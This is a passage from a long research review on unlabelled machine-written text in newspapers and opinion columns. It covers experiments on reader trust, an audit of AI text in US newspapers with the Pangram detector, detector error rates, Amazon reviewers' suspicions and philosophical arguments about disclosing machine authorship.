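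Neither experiment involved machine-written text. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Echoes of Doubt*. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched the same tools produce a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes, and a third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news headlines with images, four genuine and four AI-generated falsehoods, and said whether each event had happened.

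The Putin video raised the odds of participants calling an item fake by 16%, or about 4 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. It did so for both genuine and fake items, and participants, who were barely better than chance at telling them apart to begin with, did not improve. Many wrote that the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The potato video had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The effects of the two videos didn't differ reliably, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the warning or just to a demonstration of what the tools can do.

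The effect is modest, and only one of the study's two analyses detected it. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each participant's overall bias towards answering "fake", the groups didn't differ significantly. Neither analysis showed any improvement in discernment, which the argument for unlabelled text depends on.

People can be selectively wary when they know what to be wary of. Thorson (2024) reports in *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* that most news coverage of misinformation blames social media. In two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. Those readers had been told what to blame, but someone who catches a machine-written column in a newspaper would presumably blame newspapers, which are among the more reliable things people read.

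### Teaching readers what to look for

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims to find the persuasion strategies most common in misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then taught these strategies to participants, some of whom also read a reminder that using a persuasive strategy doesn't make a claim false.

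In the experiment, 749 American adults each rated 20 claims about recent events on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o had written the false claims, and the researchers had compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The full briefing, with the reminder, widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on average, which could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics and by almost nothing for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in every group.

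So teaching people to be careful needn't make them doubt everything. But these participants studied 13 groups of strategies, practised on examples and received feedback, and even then the average gain was uncertain. Someone who reads a bad column gets no such training, and learns to recognise a style of wording rather than tricks of persuasion.

Guo and colleagues ran the same test on language models playing the part of American adults, and one result suggests that learning to notice rhetoric can make a model worse at judging claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of strategies without the reminder, its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false ones didn't fall. Adding the reminder reversed the drop. People showed no such drop, with or without the reminder, so the result may be peculiar to that model.

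### Machine-written comments in live discussions

All of these studies warn people, brief them or show them falsehoods. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to expose people to unlabelled machine-written text and then see how they treat text by humans. The closest study is *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on online discussion.

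Researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one AI tool: a chatbot, a generator of opening lines, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies. Comments carried no labels, but people in the AI groups had the tool on their own screens and so had good reason to wonder whether others were using it.

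Participants whose platform gave them no AI tool still believed that 14% of the others were using one. Among participants with the tools, the figure was between 38% and 44%. Groups with the chatbot or the opening lines rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality than groups without AI did. Every tool led to longer comments and more dislikes.

Møller and colleagues also report that conversation got worse after AI entered a thread, even among people who weren't using it. This harmful spillover onto human writing differs somewhat from the one in question here, because the later comments may really have been worse, in which case readers were right to rate them lower. The researchers asked about quality rather than truth, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became better at spotting unreliable comments.

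In the second experiment of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing and colleagues, 2025), which had about 620 participants, an advance warning somewhat reduced trust in AI-generated information. A warning combined with a later correction had a larger effect. This distrust of machine text could exist without any change in how people treat text by humans. In the one test of spillover from labelled text, Wang and colleagues found no change in general concern about misinformation after a single article. The German quiz did raise such concern, so readers may need to fail a test themselves before they generalise.

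### How comfortable people are with AI in the news

Surveys can at least show what attitude readers bring to a column. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), for *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. According to a summary in the trade publication MediaPost, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 43% with news that a person leads and AI helps with, and 21% with news that AI mostly makes under human supervision. (MediaPost calls this trust, but the survey asked about comfort.)

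People also distinguished between tasks:

| Use of AI in news | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Checking spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translation | 53% |
| Rewriting an article for different audiences | 30% |
| Creating a realistic image when no photograph exists | 26% |
| Artificial presenters or authors | 19% |

Readers become uneasy roughly where text goes from AI-assisted to machine-written. Hausmann had a model condense a draft, which is probably closest to the third row, so most readers would be uneasy if they knew.

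Readers would seldom know from a label that a text was AI-generated. MediaPost reports that 77% of respondents get news every day, but only 19% see AI labels daily. Some of this gap may arise because people overlook labels. Asking people whether they want more labels wouldn't settle how labels affect them. In Prajod and colleagues' small Dutch study, most participants preferred the detailed notice, although it was the one that lowered their trust.

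### Why the fall in trust can't be pinned on machine-written text

Trust in news has fallen recently, though the fall may not be connected to AI-generated text. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 37% of people surveyed across 48 countries and territories said they trust most news most of the time, down from 40% in the previous three years and the lowest since the series began in 2015. In the United States, the figure fell by five points to 25%. Concern about what is real and what is fake online rose by four points to 62%, and the report lists "AI slop" among the worries that grew in Western Europe.

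Interviews were under way in January 2026, seven months before readers caught Hausmann's column, so the disputes of that summer and autumn can't have contributed to the fall in trust. Plenty of unlabelled AI text was already circulating by then, but people also had many other reasons for distrust. The Reuters Institute points to falling trust in institutions generally, politicians' attacks on journalists, and political instability in several of the countries where trust fell most.

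Average trust in news can fall without anyone changing their mind about any source. People trust news on social media much less (22%) than news overall, and the share who name social media and video networks as their main source has risen from 22% to 30% in five years. Suppose people trust 50% of the news they get elsewhere, and both trust levels stay fixed. The average still drops from 43.8% to 41.6%, because people have moved to sources they trust less. That shift took five years, so it can't account for a three-point fall in one year, but it shows how a trend in the average can be misleading.

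Causation could also run the other way. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to suspect that a machine wrote it, and a survey that measures distrust and suspicion at the same time would show a correlation whichever came first.

In the five countries where overall trust fell most, ratings of individual news brands fell far less. This fits the hopeful view, because readers may be doubting "the news" while still trusting the outlets they use, which is a kind of selectivity. But these were brands people know, and the survey can't show whether they are the accurate ones.

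### The experiment that nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested the full claim, that readers who come across unlabelled machine-written text become better at judging what other people write. Licenji and Hoxha could find a direction of effect on trust in only 15 of their 47 studies, and those concerned news that researchers had attributed to AI. A proper test would need at least four groups, each reading a newspaper's opinion page for several weeks:

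| Group | Columns on the page |
|---|---|
| 1 | All written by people |
| 2 | Some obviously machine-written, without labels |
| 3 | The same columns as group 2, with labels |
| 4 | Some machine-written but carefully edited, without labels |

All participants would then read the same new human-written columns, half of them built on a claim the researchers know to be false. Nobody would mention AI until the end. If group 2 then separated true claims from false ones better than group 1, the argument for unlabelled text would have its first direct support. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether readers learn more from discovering machine authorship than from being told about it. Group 4 matters because real opinion pages contain some machine-written columns that readers notice and some that they miss, and the missed ones could cancel any benefit from the rest.

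To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in trust after the German quiz, researchers would need about 6,300 readers in each group. If only a quarter of readers noticed anything, the average effect would be a quarter as big, and each group would need about 100,000 readers. A newspaper with many subscribers could recruit 6,300 per group, as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* has done twice for experiments with pictures and videos. But it would also have to print machine-written columns without telling its readers, which most editors would refuse to do.

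Researchers could partly answer this question without deceiving anyone. *Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the same people more than once and combined their answers with records of what they had read online. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media later. The same method would work for machine-written text, with a detector in place of a list of fake news sites. People who read a lot of machine-written text probably differ from other readers to begin with, but repeated surveys would at least show whether their trust fell before or after they came across it.

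## Audits of published text and of readers' suspicion

To track readers' exposure to machine-written text, researchers would need a detector that is reliable across thousands of articles. A team led by Jenna Russell at the University of Maryland ran such a detector on American newspapers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Their audit provides the best estimate of how much unlabelled machine-written text newspapers publish, and the main measurement supporting the claim that such text spreads unreliable content.

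### What the audit counted

From mid-June to mid-September 2025, the auditors downloaded 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers and ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing, so it flagged about 9% as at least partly AI-generated.

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Half of the smaller papers had rates below 3%, so a minority of them account for much of the gap. Boone Newsmedia had the highest rate of any owner, at 20.9%, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at about 28%. Someone who read only big national papers in 2025 would have had little machine-written news to learn from.

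Newspapers rarely told readers about their use of AI. The auditors checked 100 flagged articles by hand and found five disclosures, according to the version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* in the proceedings of the ACL, a conference on language technology. Another version reports seven disclosures in a sample of 200 articles, each from a different newspaper. Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, so readers couldn't look up what the newspaper allowed.

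Labels on articles would also miss some machine-written text, because a reporter who writes a story without AI can still quote a statement that somebody else drafted with a chatbot. Of the articles with long quotations that Pangram classified as human-written, 3.4% contained a quotation that it flagged as AI.

### Opinion pages

For opinion writing, the auditors collected 44,803 pieces that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. The finding that opinion pieces are 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text comes from the summer of 2025 alone:

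| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% | 7 |
| *New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

The combined news rate is so close to the *Post*'s and the *Journal*'s that the *Times* must have contributed few of the news articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the ratio would be about 4.3.

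Pangram labelled most of the flagged opinion pieces (86.5%) as mixed, and only about 0.6% of all opinion pieces that summer as AI-generated. Guest contributors, especially politicians, executives and scientists, wrote most of the flagged pieces. The rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

### Whether the flags are right

The audit cites a false positive rate of 0.001% on news, or one article in 100,000, from Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. In the auditors' own check, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. That rate of 0.10% (interval 0.04% to 0.23%) is a hundred times the company's figure, but it hardly affects the totals. Even at 0.23%, false flags would make up only about 0.2 of the 9 percentage points.

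The check counted mixed verdicts as flags, which matters because most flagged opinion pieces are mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among pre-ChatGPT essays when only Pangram's "AI" label counted, but a much higher rate when "mixed" labels counted too. The detector seems to work better on newspaper opinion pieces than on admissions essays.

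In outside tests of newer versions, Pangram rarely flagged human writing, and its errors were more often missed machine-written text than false alarms. Epoch AI tested it on passages by well-known authors and by three language models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used scientific abstracts and had 23 models rewrite them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from a control period, when machine-written pages should have been rare or absent.

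| Test | Human texts flagged | Machine-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 from a basic prompt; 30 of 297 that imitated a particular author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | Most rewrites by one new model from Meta |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of a set of non-English texts |

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out how new models affect detection. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually worked on the next one, but sometimes it failed badly. In the worst case, it caught over 99% of one model's rewrites but only 3.8% of its successor's. An audit could therefore report a fall in machine writing when writers had only switched to a newer model.

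The audit's highest rate, 31% for articles in languages other than English, is harder to interpret because some of those articles may be machine translations. To measure the effect of translation, the auditors had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered Pangram's scores by 13 points on average, so it is more likely to make the detector miss machine writing than to make it flag human writing. But Las Vergnas notes that, according to its documentation, Pangram 4.1 is not meant to judge AI translations.

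Light editing is a more serious problem for the audit. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them, and 80% of more recent abstracts edited the same way. A flag is therefore good evidence that a model changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it wrote the text, and some of the 9% is probably AI-assisted rather than machine-written. In the same study, Pangram missed more than 96% of machine-written abstracts that had been processed to sound human, so authors who do this can avoid detection by the audit as well as by readers.

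Commercial detectors were also less accurate on passages under 50 words in the benchmark by Jabarian and Imas, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*. Opinion columns are far longer, but many of the forum comments that Brennan gave up on probably aren't.

The auditors compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero's verdicts matched 490 of Pangram's 500 human verdicts but only 392 of its 500 AI verdicts. Across the whole dataset, excluding mixed articles, GPTZero would put the share of machine-written articles at about 5.9%, close to Pangram's 5.2%, even though the two detectors would classify many of the articles differently.

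The auditors also looked at ten reporters with several flagged articles each. Pangram flagged almost nothing that these reporters had published before ChatGPT's release, but it flagged 40% of their work in 2025. If their natural style simply resembled a model's, Pangram would have flagged their earlier work too. None of the ten had disclosed any use of AI.

A low average error rate doesn't help a writer whose work a detector misjudges. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026) that a prospective client had run her sample through several detectors, which flagged it as AI-generated. She says she wrote all of it herself, and has since changed how she writes.

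### Pangram's stake in the result

Pangram's founders, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, co-wrote the audit, and the University of Maryland lists two of their co-authors as working with the company. The university's article about the audit also draws on a Pangram news release. The company has an interest in the finding that undisclosed machine writing is common. In 2026 it raised nine million dollars from a venture capital firm and agreed to provide detection for readers of the newsletter platform Substack, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026).

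Pangram also did well in Russell's earlier study of expert readers, where it was the only detector to beat all five experts individually, with a success rate of 99.3% (eSchool News, 2025). But Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago, who have no evident tie to the company, have since confirmed its low rate of false positives. It was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The company's involvement is therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt the 9% figure, but a better reason for caution about the audit's analysis of false claims, which depended more on the researchers' judgement and which nobody else seems to have repeated.

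### Where the figure of 8.2 comes from

For that analysis, the auditors reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or fabricated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written, a ratio of 8.2 to 1.

The ratio compares articles, not claims. Suppose each article makes 20 claims that somebody could check, and each faulty article gets one of them wrong. Then about 2% of the claims in the machine-written articles are false, compared with 0.25% in the human-written ones. A reader who rejected everything in the machine-written articles would be wrong about 98% of it. (Some real articles were much worse. In one report of a board of commissioners' meeting, most of the quotations didn't appear in the transcript.)

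The ratio is also imprecise, because it rests on five faulty human-written articles. A standard 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 20. If the auditors missed errors in three other human-written articles, counting those would lower the ratio to 5.1. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the auditors which articles were machine-written, and if they knew, they could easily have searched those articles harder.

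A false claim in a machine-written article may come from a person rather than the machine. One of the audit's examples is a sentence in the *LA Sentinel* that begins "We know that 52 percent of adult women across this country are on Medicaid", when the true figure is 19%. The first person suggests that the newspaper may have been quoting somebody, and the mistake could be the speaker's.

The auditors describe no attempt to match the two groups by newspaper, owner or topic, so other differences between the articles could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, a single difference (such as coming from a paper with no copy editor) would have to be at least 8.2 times as common among the machine-written articles and make a false claim at least 8.2 times as likely. Newspaper size can't explain the whole gap, because about three quarters of the articles with known circulation came from papers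 selling 50,000 copies or fewer. Even if every machine-written article came from a paper that small, such papers would be only about 1.3 times as common among the machine-written articles.

Weak editing is a more plausible explanation. A newspaper that prints a model's output without reading it would probably also print a tired reporter's mistakes. Readers have reason to be wary of the article whether the fault lies with the model or the lack of an editor. The distinction matters more to newspapers, which could hire an editor and keep using the model.

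The result partly supports both sides. Opponents of unlabelled text can point out that machine-written news seems much less reliable and that almost none of it is labelled. Defenders can reply that readers who learn to distrust it are distrusting the right articles, as better discernment requires. The invented figures in the example with 100 columns, 90% and 60% reliable, are close to the audit's 95% and 59% if a reliable article is one without a false claim.

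But most of the articles with false claims are human-written. If the two error rates hold across the whole dataset, and mixed articles are left out, about 4.5% of all articles are human-written with at least one false claim and 2.1% are machine-written with at least one. A reader who rejected every machine-written article would still meet about two thirds of the faulty ones.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to opinion pages. The analysis left out mixed articles, which make up most of the flagged opinion pieces, and the auditors didn't check opinion pieces for false claims.

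### Guest columns and politicians' columns in 2026

Albergotti repeated the exercise for Semafor with 310 guest columns from the same three newspapers. Pangram labelled 10 of them as AI and found some AI text in another 40, for a combined 16% of the total. Of these 50, the *Journal* published 21, the *Post* 17 and the *Times* 12. Albergotti was surprised that there were so few.

The audit's 4.56% may be lower than the later 16% only because the audit included staff columnists, who hardly use AI. If guests wrote 28% of the opinion pieces in the audit and staff used no AI, the rate among guests was already 16% in 2025.

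The rate was much higher in New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026). The news site tested 54 opinion articles that elected officials had published since 1 May in three New York publications, and Pangram found AI text in 28 of them. None carried a disclosure. When reporters asked the officials, nine confirmed that they or a co-author had used AI, for ten articles between them. Four denied it, five couldn't be sure, and nine didn't reply.

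These answers offer a rare chance to compare a detector's results with what the people responsible for the text say. At the false positive rate from the audit, only about one such test in 20 would contain any false flags, so it would be surprising if Pangram were wrong about all four officials who denied using AI. They may still have answered honestly, since an aide or co-author may have used a model without telling them. The reporters contacted only officials whose articles Pangram had flagged, so their test can't show how many machine-written articles Pangram missed.

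Most of the officials who confirmed using AI said they used it in a limited way, and none admitted to generating a whole article. One city council member's team had a model suggest edits as a last step. A state assembly member's office used one to shorten an article after the newspaper asked it to cut more than 800 words. If these accounts are accurate, some of the 28 articles are AI-assisted, which is consistent with the results on light editing.

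Even a professional editor can miss AI use. Akum Norder of the Albany *Times Union* said an article by the city's mayor had raised no suspicion because the first draft contained punctuation errors and the style resembled the mayor's four earlier pieces. The mayor's office has since acknowledged that AI helped with the writing. Peter Sterne of *City & State* said his publication had relied on the honour system and would now run every submission through detectors.

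### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Dibia used Amazon to study what ordinary readers noticed, which none of these counts measures. Customers there sometimes allege, unprompted, that a book was machine-written.

In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 1,577 reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories, from gardening to generative AI. Dibia analysed suspicion in the 863 reviews that gave a book one to three stars. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted scores of 5 or more as suspicion. A second model gave almost identical scores on a sample. Dibia also scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with its classification of 49.

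By this measure, 38 of the 863 reviews (4.4%) voiced suspicion. On closer reading, two of the 38 made no claim about AI, and one of those was from 2018, when the reviewer could only have meant a human ghostwriter. Suspicion was most common in reviews of books about generative AI (13 of 37), and all 13 of those reviews were of the same three titles. Across the other seven categories, 3% of reviews voiced suspicion, ranging from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

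### What sets suspicion off

Dibia had two models classify the main evidence in each of the remaining 36 reviews:

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as strange images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

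Only two reviewers relied mainly on factual errors. The rest mostly reacted to how the book read or looked, so their suspicion would help them avoid false claims only if badly written books also tend to be inaccurate.

Some of the suspicion was certainly wrong, because it concerned books published before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer in 2024 called most of a 2018 book AI-generated, and another in 2025 thought a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. These readers had presumably learned about machine writing elsewhere and then blamed it for a human author's faults. Opponents of unlabelled text worry about this kind of spillover, but two reviews can't show how common it is.

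Several reviewers, like the inexperienced readers in Russell's study, treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experts in that study treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

Suspicion of AI also varies with a book's subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 7% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. Readers may think of AI more readily when they are reading about it, but books about AI may also be machine-written more often. Reviews alone can't separate the two explanations.

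### Ratings, and the readers who suspect nothing

Reviewers who suspected AI gave one star 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the other low-star reviews. As with Tuzko's Ukrainian readers, it is unclear whether the suspicion or the low opinion came first.

Their complaints were hardly reflected in the overall scores. Dibia collected 18 critical reviews of *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, and 9 of them called it machine-written, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars. Dibia makes no claim about whether any of the books were machine-written. Books that attracted suspicion didn't rank significantly lower on the bestseller lists than books that attracted none, but this comparison leaves out any books that suspicion kept off the lists.

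The analysis covers only reviews of three stars or fewer, so it also leaves out readers who suspected AI but liked the book anyway, as Claudia Sahm did with Druckenmiller's column. This makes suspicion look more damaging than it would if satisfied readers were included.

Readers who suspected nothing are even harder to find, because they had nothing to report. If a machine-written book has 1,000 readers and ten post reviews saying a machine wrote it, those ten may be the only ones who noticed, or 500 may have noticed and 490 not written about it. The reviews would be the same in both cases, but the book would have fooled 99% of its readers in the first case and half in the second. The 3% looks low beside an estimate, cited by Dibia, that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, but bestsellers may contain less of it than other new books.

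Running a detector over the same books wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Dibia points out, either the detector or the reader could be wrong when they disagree. To count the readers who notice nothing, researchers need texts whose origin they already know, and they have to question everyone who read them, as Zhu and Molnar did with emails.

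## The case for disclosing machine authorship

The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that most readers soon won't care whether a machine wrote what they read. In *You will learn to love AI writing* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he compares machine-written text to Paul Simon's song "American Tune". Simon took one of its melodies from Bach, who had taken it from a 1601 love song by Hans Leo Hassler. Few listeners know this, and Cowen doubts that many would mind.

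*Show Us the Prompts*, an August 2026 Quillette essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the writer Richard Hanania as saying that if a brilliant young thinker turned out to have generated every word with a machine, Hanania would hope for more of the same. Boudry has enjoyed AI-generated poems and jokes, often more because he knew where they came from. But when he discovers that a machine wrote an essay meant to persuade him, he resents it and loses interest at once.

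A melody makes no claims, so listeners don't need to know whether Hassler believed his tune. But a column makes many claims that its readers can't check, so they have to rely on someone.

### The author's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn by being told. The blogger TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that a model's sentences can't serve as the testimony of the person who publishes them.

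TsviBT imagines two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts, and argues that the difference matters because readers use the words to learn about the thinking behind them. When someone asserts something, readers assume that the author believes it, came to believe it in a way that usually leads to the truth, and will explain or reconsider it if asked. They also remember who was right about what, so the author's reputation is at stake. A person who publishes a model's sentence as their own invites these assumptions without necessarily having held the belief.

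Readers also need to know where a claim started. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. If Bob and Carol both heard it from Eve, David has only one witness.

The same could happen with columns. Suppose three economists each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a reader starts with no opinion. If they reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three got the answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the economists disclose what they did. (Economists who trained on the same textbooks aren't fully independent either, so the real difference would be smaller.)

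TsviBT's most disputed premise is that models lack the kind of thinking behind human words. One commenter objected that models already look things up, run code and correct themselves. But the argument doesn't need this premise. A moderator of LessWrong, a discussion forum whose AI policy draws on the essay, points out that it is enough that someone other than the stated author produced the text. When asked why they are so confident of a claim, the stated author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't.

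### Ghostwriters and signatures

An author can, however, adopt words that someone else supplied. Gigot defended Druckenmiller's column on this basis, telling Roush that what matters is the argument the author "makes and stands behind". He also suspects that staff helped Druckenmiller with his earlier columns. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, largely agrees. He thinks readers roughly understand that presidents and chief executives don't write their own columns, so he considers disclosure less pressing, even when the ghostwriter is a model. He would instead make editors responsible for finding out who or what did the writing and for ensuring that the signatory stands behind every word.

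Kennedy accepts the comparison between models and human ghostwriters, and would disclose the ghostwriters as well. He makes an exception for speeches, because a politician who has to deliver one will probably engage with it more than with a column that few people will read. The comparison is a good reason to treat ghostwriters and models alike, but a newspaper could do that by labelling both.

Ghostwriting has never been as uncontroversial as Gigot's defence requires. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100 years old?*, traces the unease back more than a century. Some readers feel deceived even though books usually name the ghostwriter somewhere, if only as a "friend" in the acknowledgements. Named authors also don't always take responsibility for the text. Kristi Noem, a former US homeland security secretary, blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly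 indicated that she had met Kim Jong Un.

Tofel's argument also depends on readers knowing that ghostwriting is customary. They may know that presidents use ghostwriters, but they have no similar reason to expect one behind a column by a doctor or a teacher. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't suspect a chatbot behind a job application. One commenter on TsviBT's essay thinks people tolerated ghostwriting mainly because its price kept it rare, and a chatbot costs very little.

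People who sincerely endorse AI-generated text can still mislead readers about what they think. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, contrasts choosing words with nodding along to words already on the page. People who nod along tend to accept words that are only approximately right. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that writers approved paragraphs that made them sound more extreme than the ones they had written themselves.

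The AI researcher Neel Nanda suggested on LessWrong that authors could simply declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. This is one moderator's impression, but Röttger's results suggest the same.

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer at the computer company Oxide, has the opposite worry, that authors who volunteer their use of a model are distancing themselves from the content. Nielsen (2026) quotes him in *Using LLMs at Oxide*. A disclosure could become an excuse, but authors can prevent that by adding that they checked the text and will answer for it. Readers of Druckenmiller's column would have found such a statement more useful than silence.

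### Tools that supply sentences

Writers don't usually disclose that they used a word processor, and Daniel Kodsi, who edits the *Philosophers' Magazine*, argues that AI is "simply another such support", like the dictionaries, editors and style guides that writers have always relied on. He thinks the purpose of writing is to communicate, so readers should ask whether a text is true or useful before they ask who produced each sentence.

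The comparison works well for tools that leave the author to decide what each sentence claims. An author who finds a word in a dictionary still judges whether it fits. But when a model drafts a column, the draft also determines which objections are answered and how confident the column sounds, and the author may not notice that these were decisions.

A writing coach answers Kodsi in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*. The coach argues that academics publish largely to expose their results to criticism. When one claim fails, scholars who wrote their own paragraphs can tell which others must change because they know how their claims support one another, whereas someone who signed a model's paragraphs may not know. The coach admits that the argument could be wrong. It applies to guest columnists only if they take part in the debate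 after publication.

Kodsi also assumes that an author can have an idea first and hand over the wording afterwards. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, denies that thoughts are fully formed before they are put into words, and says they are much vaguer than the resulting sentences suggest. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, separates the tasks. Quick drafting can improve an argument by letting the author test more versions of it. But an author who has a model first put the problem into words may end up with a better text and worse judgement.

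If Fourie is right, readers would want to know at what stage the writer used a model. Hausmann wrote a long draft before a model condensed it, so he did the work that Fourie thinks authors should do themselves. A columnist who started from a one-line prompt did not do that work, though the two columns might look equally polished.

### When authorship matters

In *Which Hunt?*, the journalist Chua (2026) complains that people ask only whether a writer used AI, when they should also ask whether it matters for that kind of text. She thinks it matters when a work is supposed to come from a particular person. For example, people feel cheated by a singer who mimes at a live concert. She thinks it also matters when readers are rewarding the form of the words as much as the ideas, as they do with fiction.

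Chua thinks authorship matters less when readers mainly want ideas or information. Before chatbots existed, Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg used software that found patterns in financial data and added text to stories under reporters' bylines. She says the same of many opinion columns, since readers don't expect a head of state to have personally written a column in the *Wall Street Journal*.

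A commenter on TsviBT's essay compares two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if a model had found it, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless if a model had made them up, whether or not readers could tell.

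Opinion columns usually contain both arguments that readers can assess for themselves and views they have to take on trust. A reader who knows some economics can follow Hausmann's reasoning about saving and investment without trusting him. But a reader who wants to know how an experienced investor sees the bond market has to trust Druckenmiller, and his column is useful for that only if the ideas are really his. Chua's contrast between ideas and authenticity doesn't hold for columns like that. Gigot seems to recognise this, since he insisted in his statement that nobody could doubt the opinion was genuine.

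### The trouble readers take

Readers also put work into a text. If a sentence makes no sense at first, they usually assume it makes sense to the author and try again, which philosophers call the principle of charity. In a newsletter post, also called *Show Us the Prompts*, Boudry argues that machine prose exploits this charity, because readers have to go slowly through every sentence before they realise there is "nobody home".

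Oxide's document on how its staff should use models describes a "social contract" in which the writer has worked harder than the reader. Manson quotes the passage at greater length in *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing*. A reader who struggles with an idea can normally assume that the writer understood it, but someone who publishes a model's prose may not even have read it. *The revolt of the reader* (Cantrill, 2026) concludes that nobody should have to labour over a sentence that its writer didn't work to create.

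A commenter on the Daily Nous post noticed this while experimenting with Claude. Some of its reasoning was hard to follow, and the commenter had no confidence that working through it would be worth the effort. The commenter realised only then how much they had always trusted human authors.

An example with invented figures shows how a lack of labels can harm both readers and writers. Suppose a difficult passage takes 10 minutes to work out, and a reader values understanding it as much as 15 minutes of their time. Trying is worthwhile if the chance that the passage makes sense is above two thirds. Suppose that chance is 90% for passages written by people and 40% for those written by a model and checked by nobody. If there are equally many of each and none are labelled, the chance for any given passage is 65%, so the reader should skip them all. People who write difficult but sensible passages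 then lose readers because of what others publish. With labels, the reader can skip the machine-written passages and still work through the human ones.

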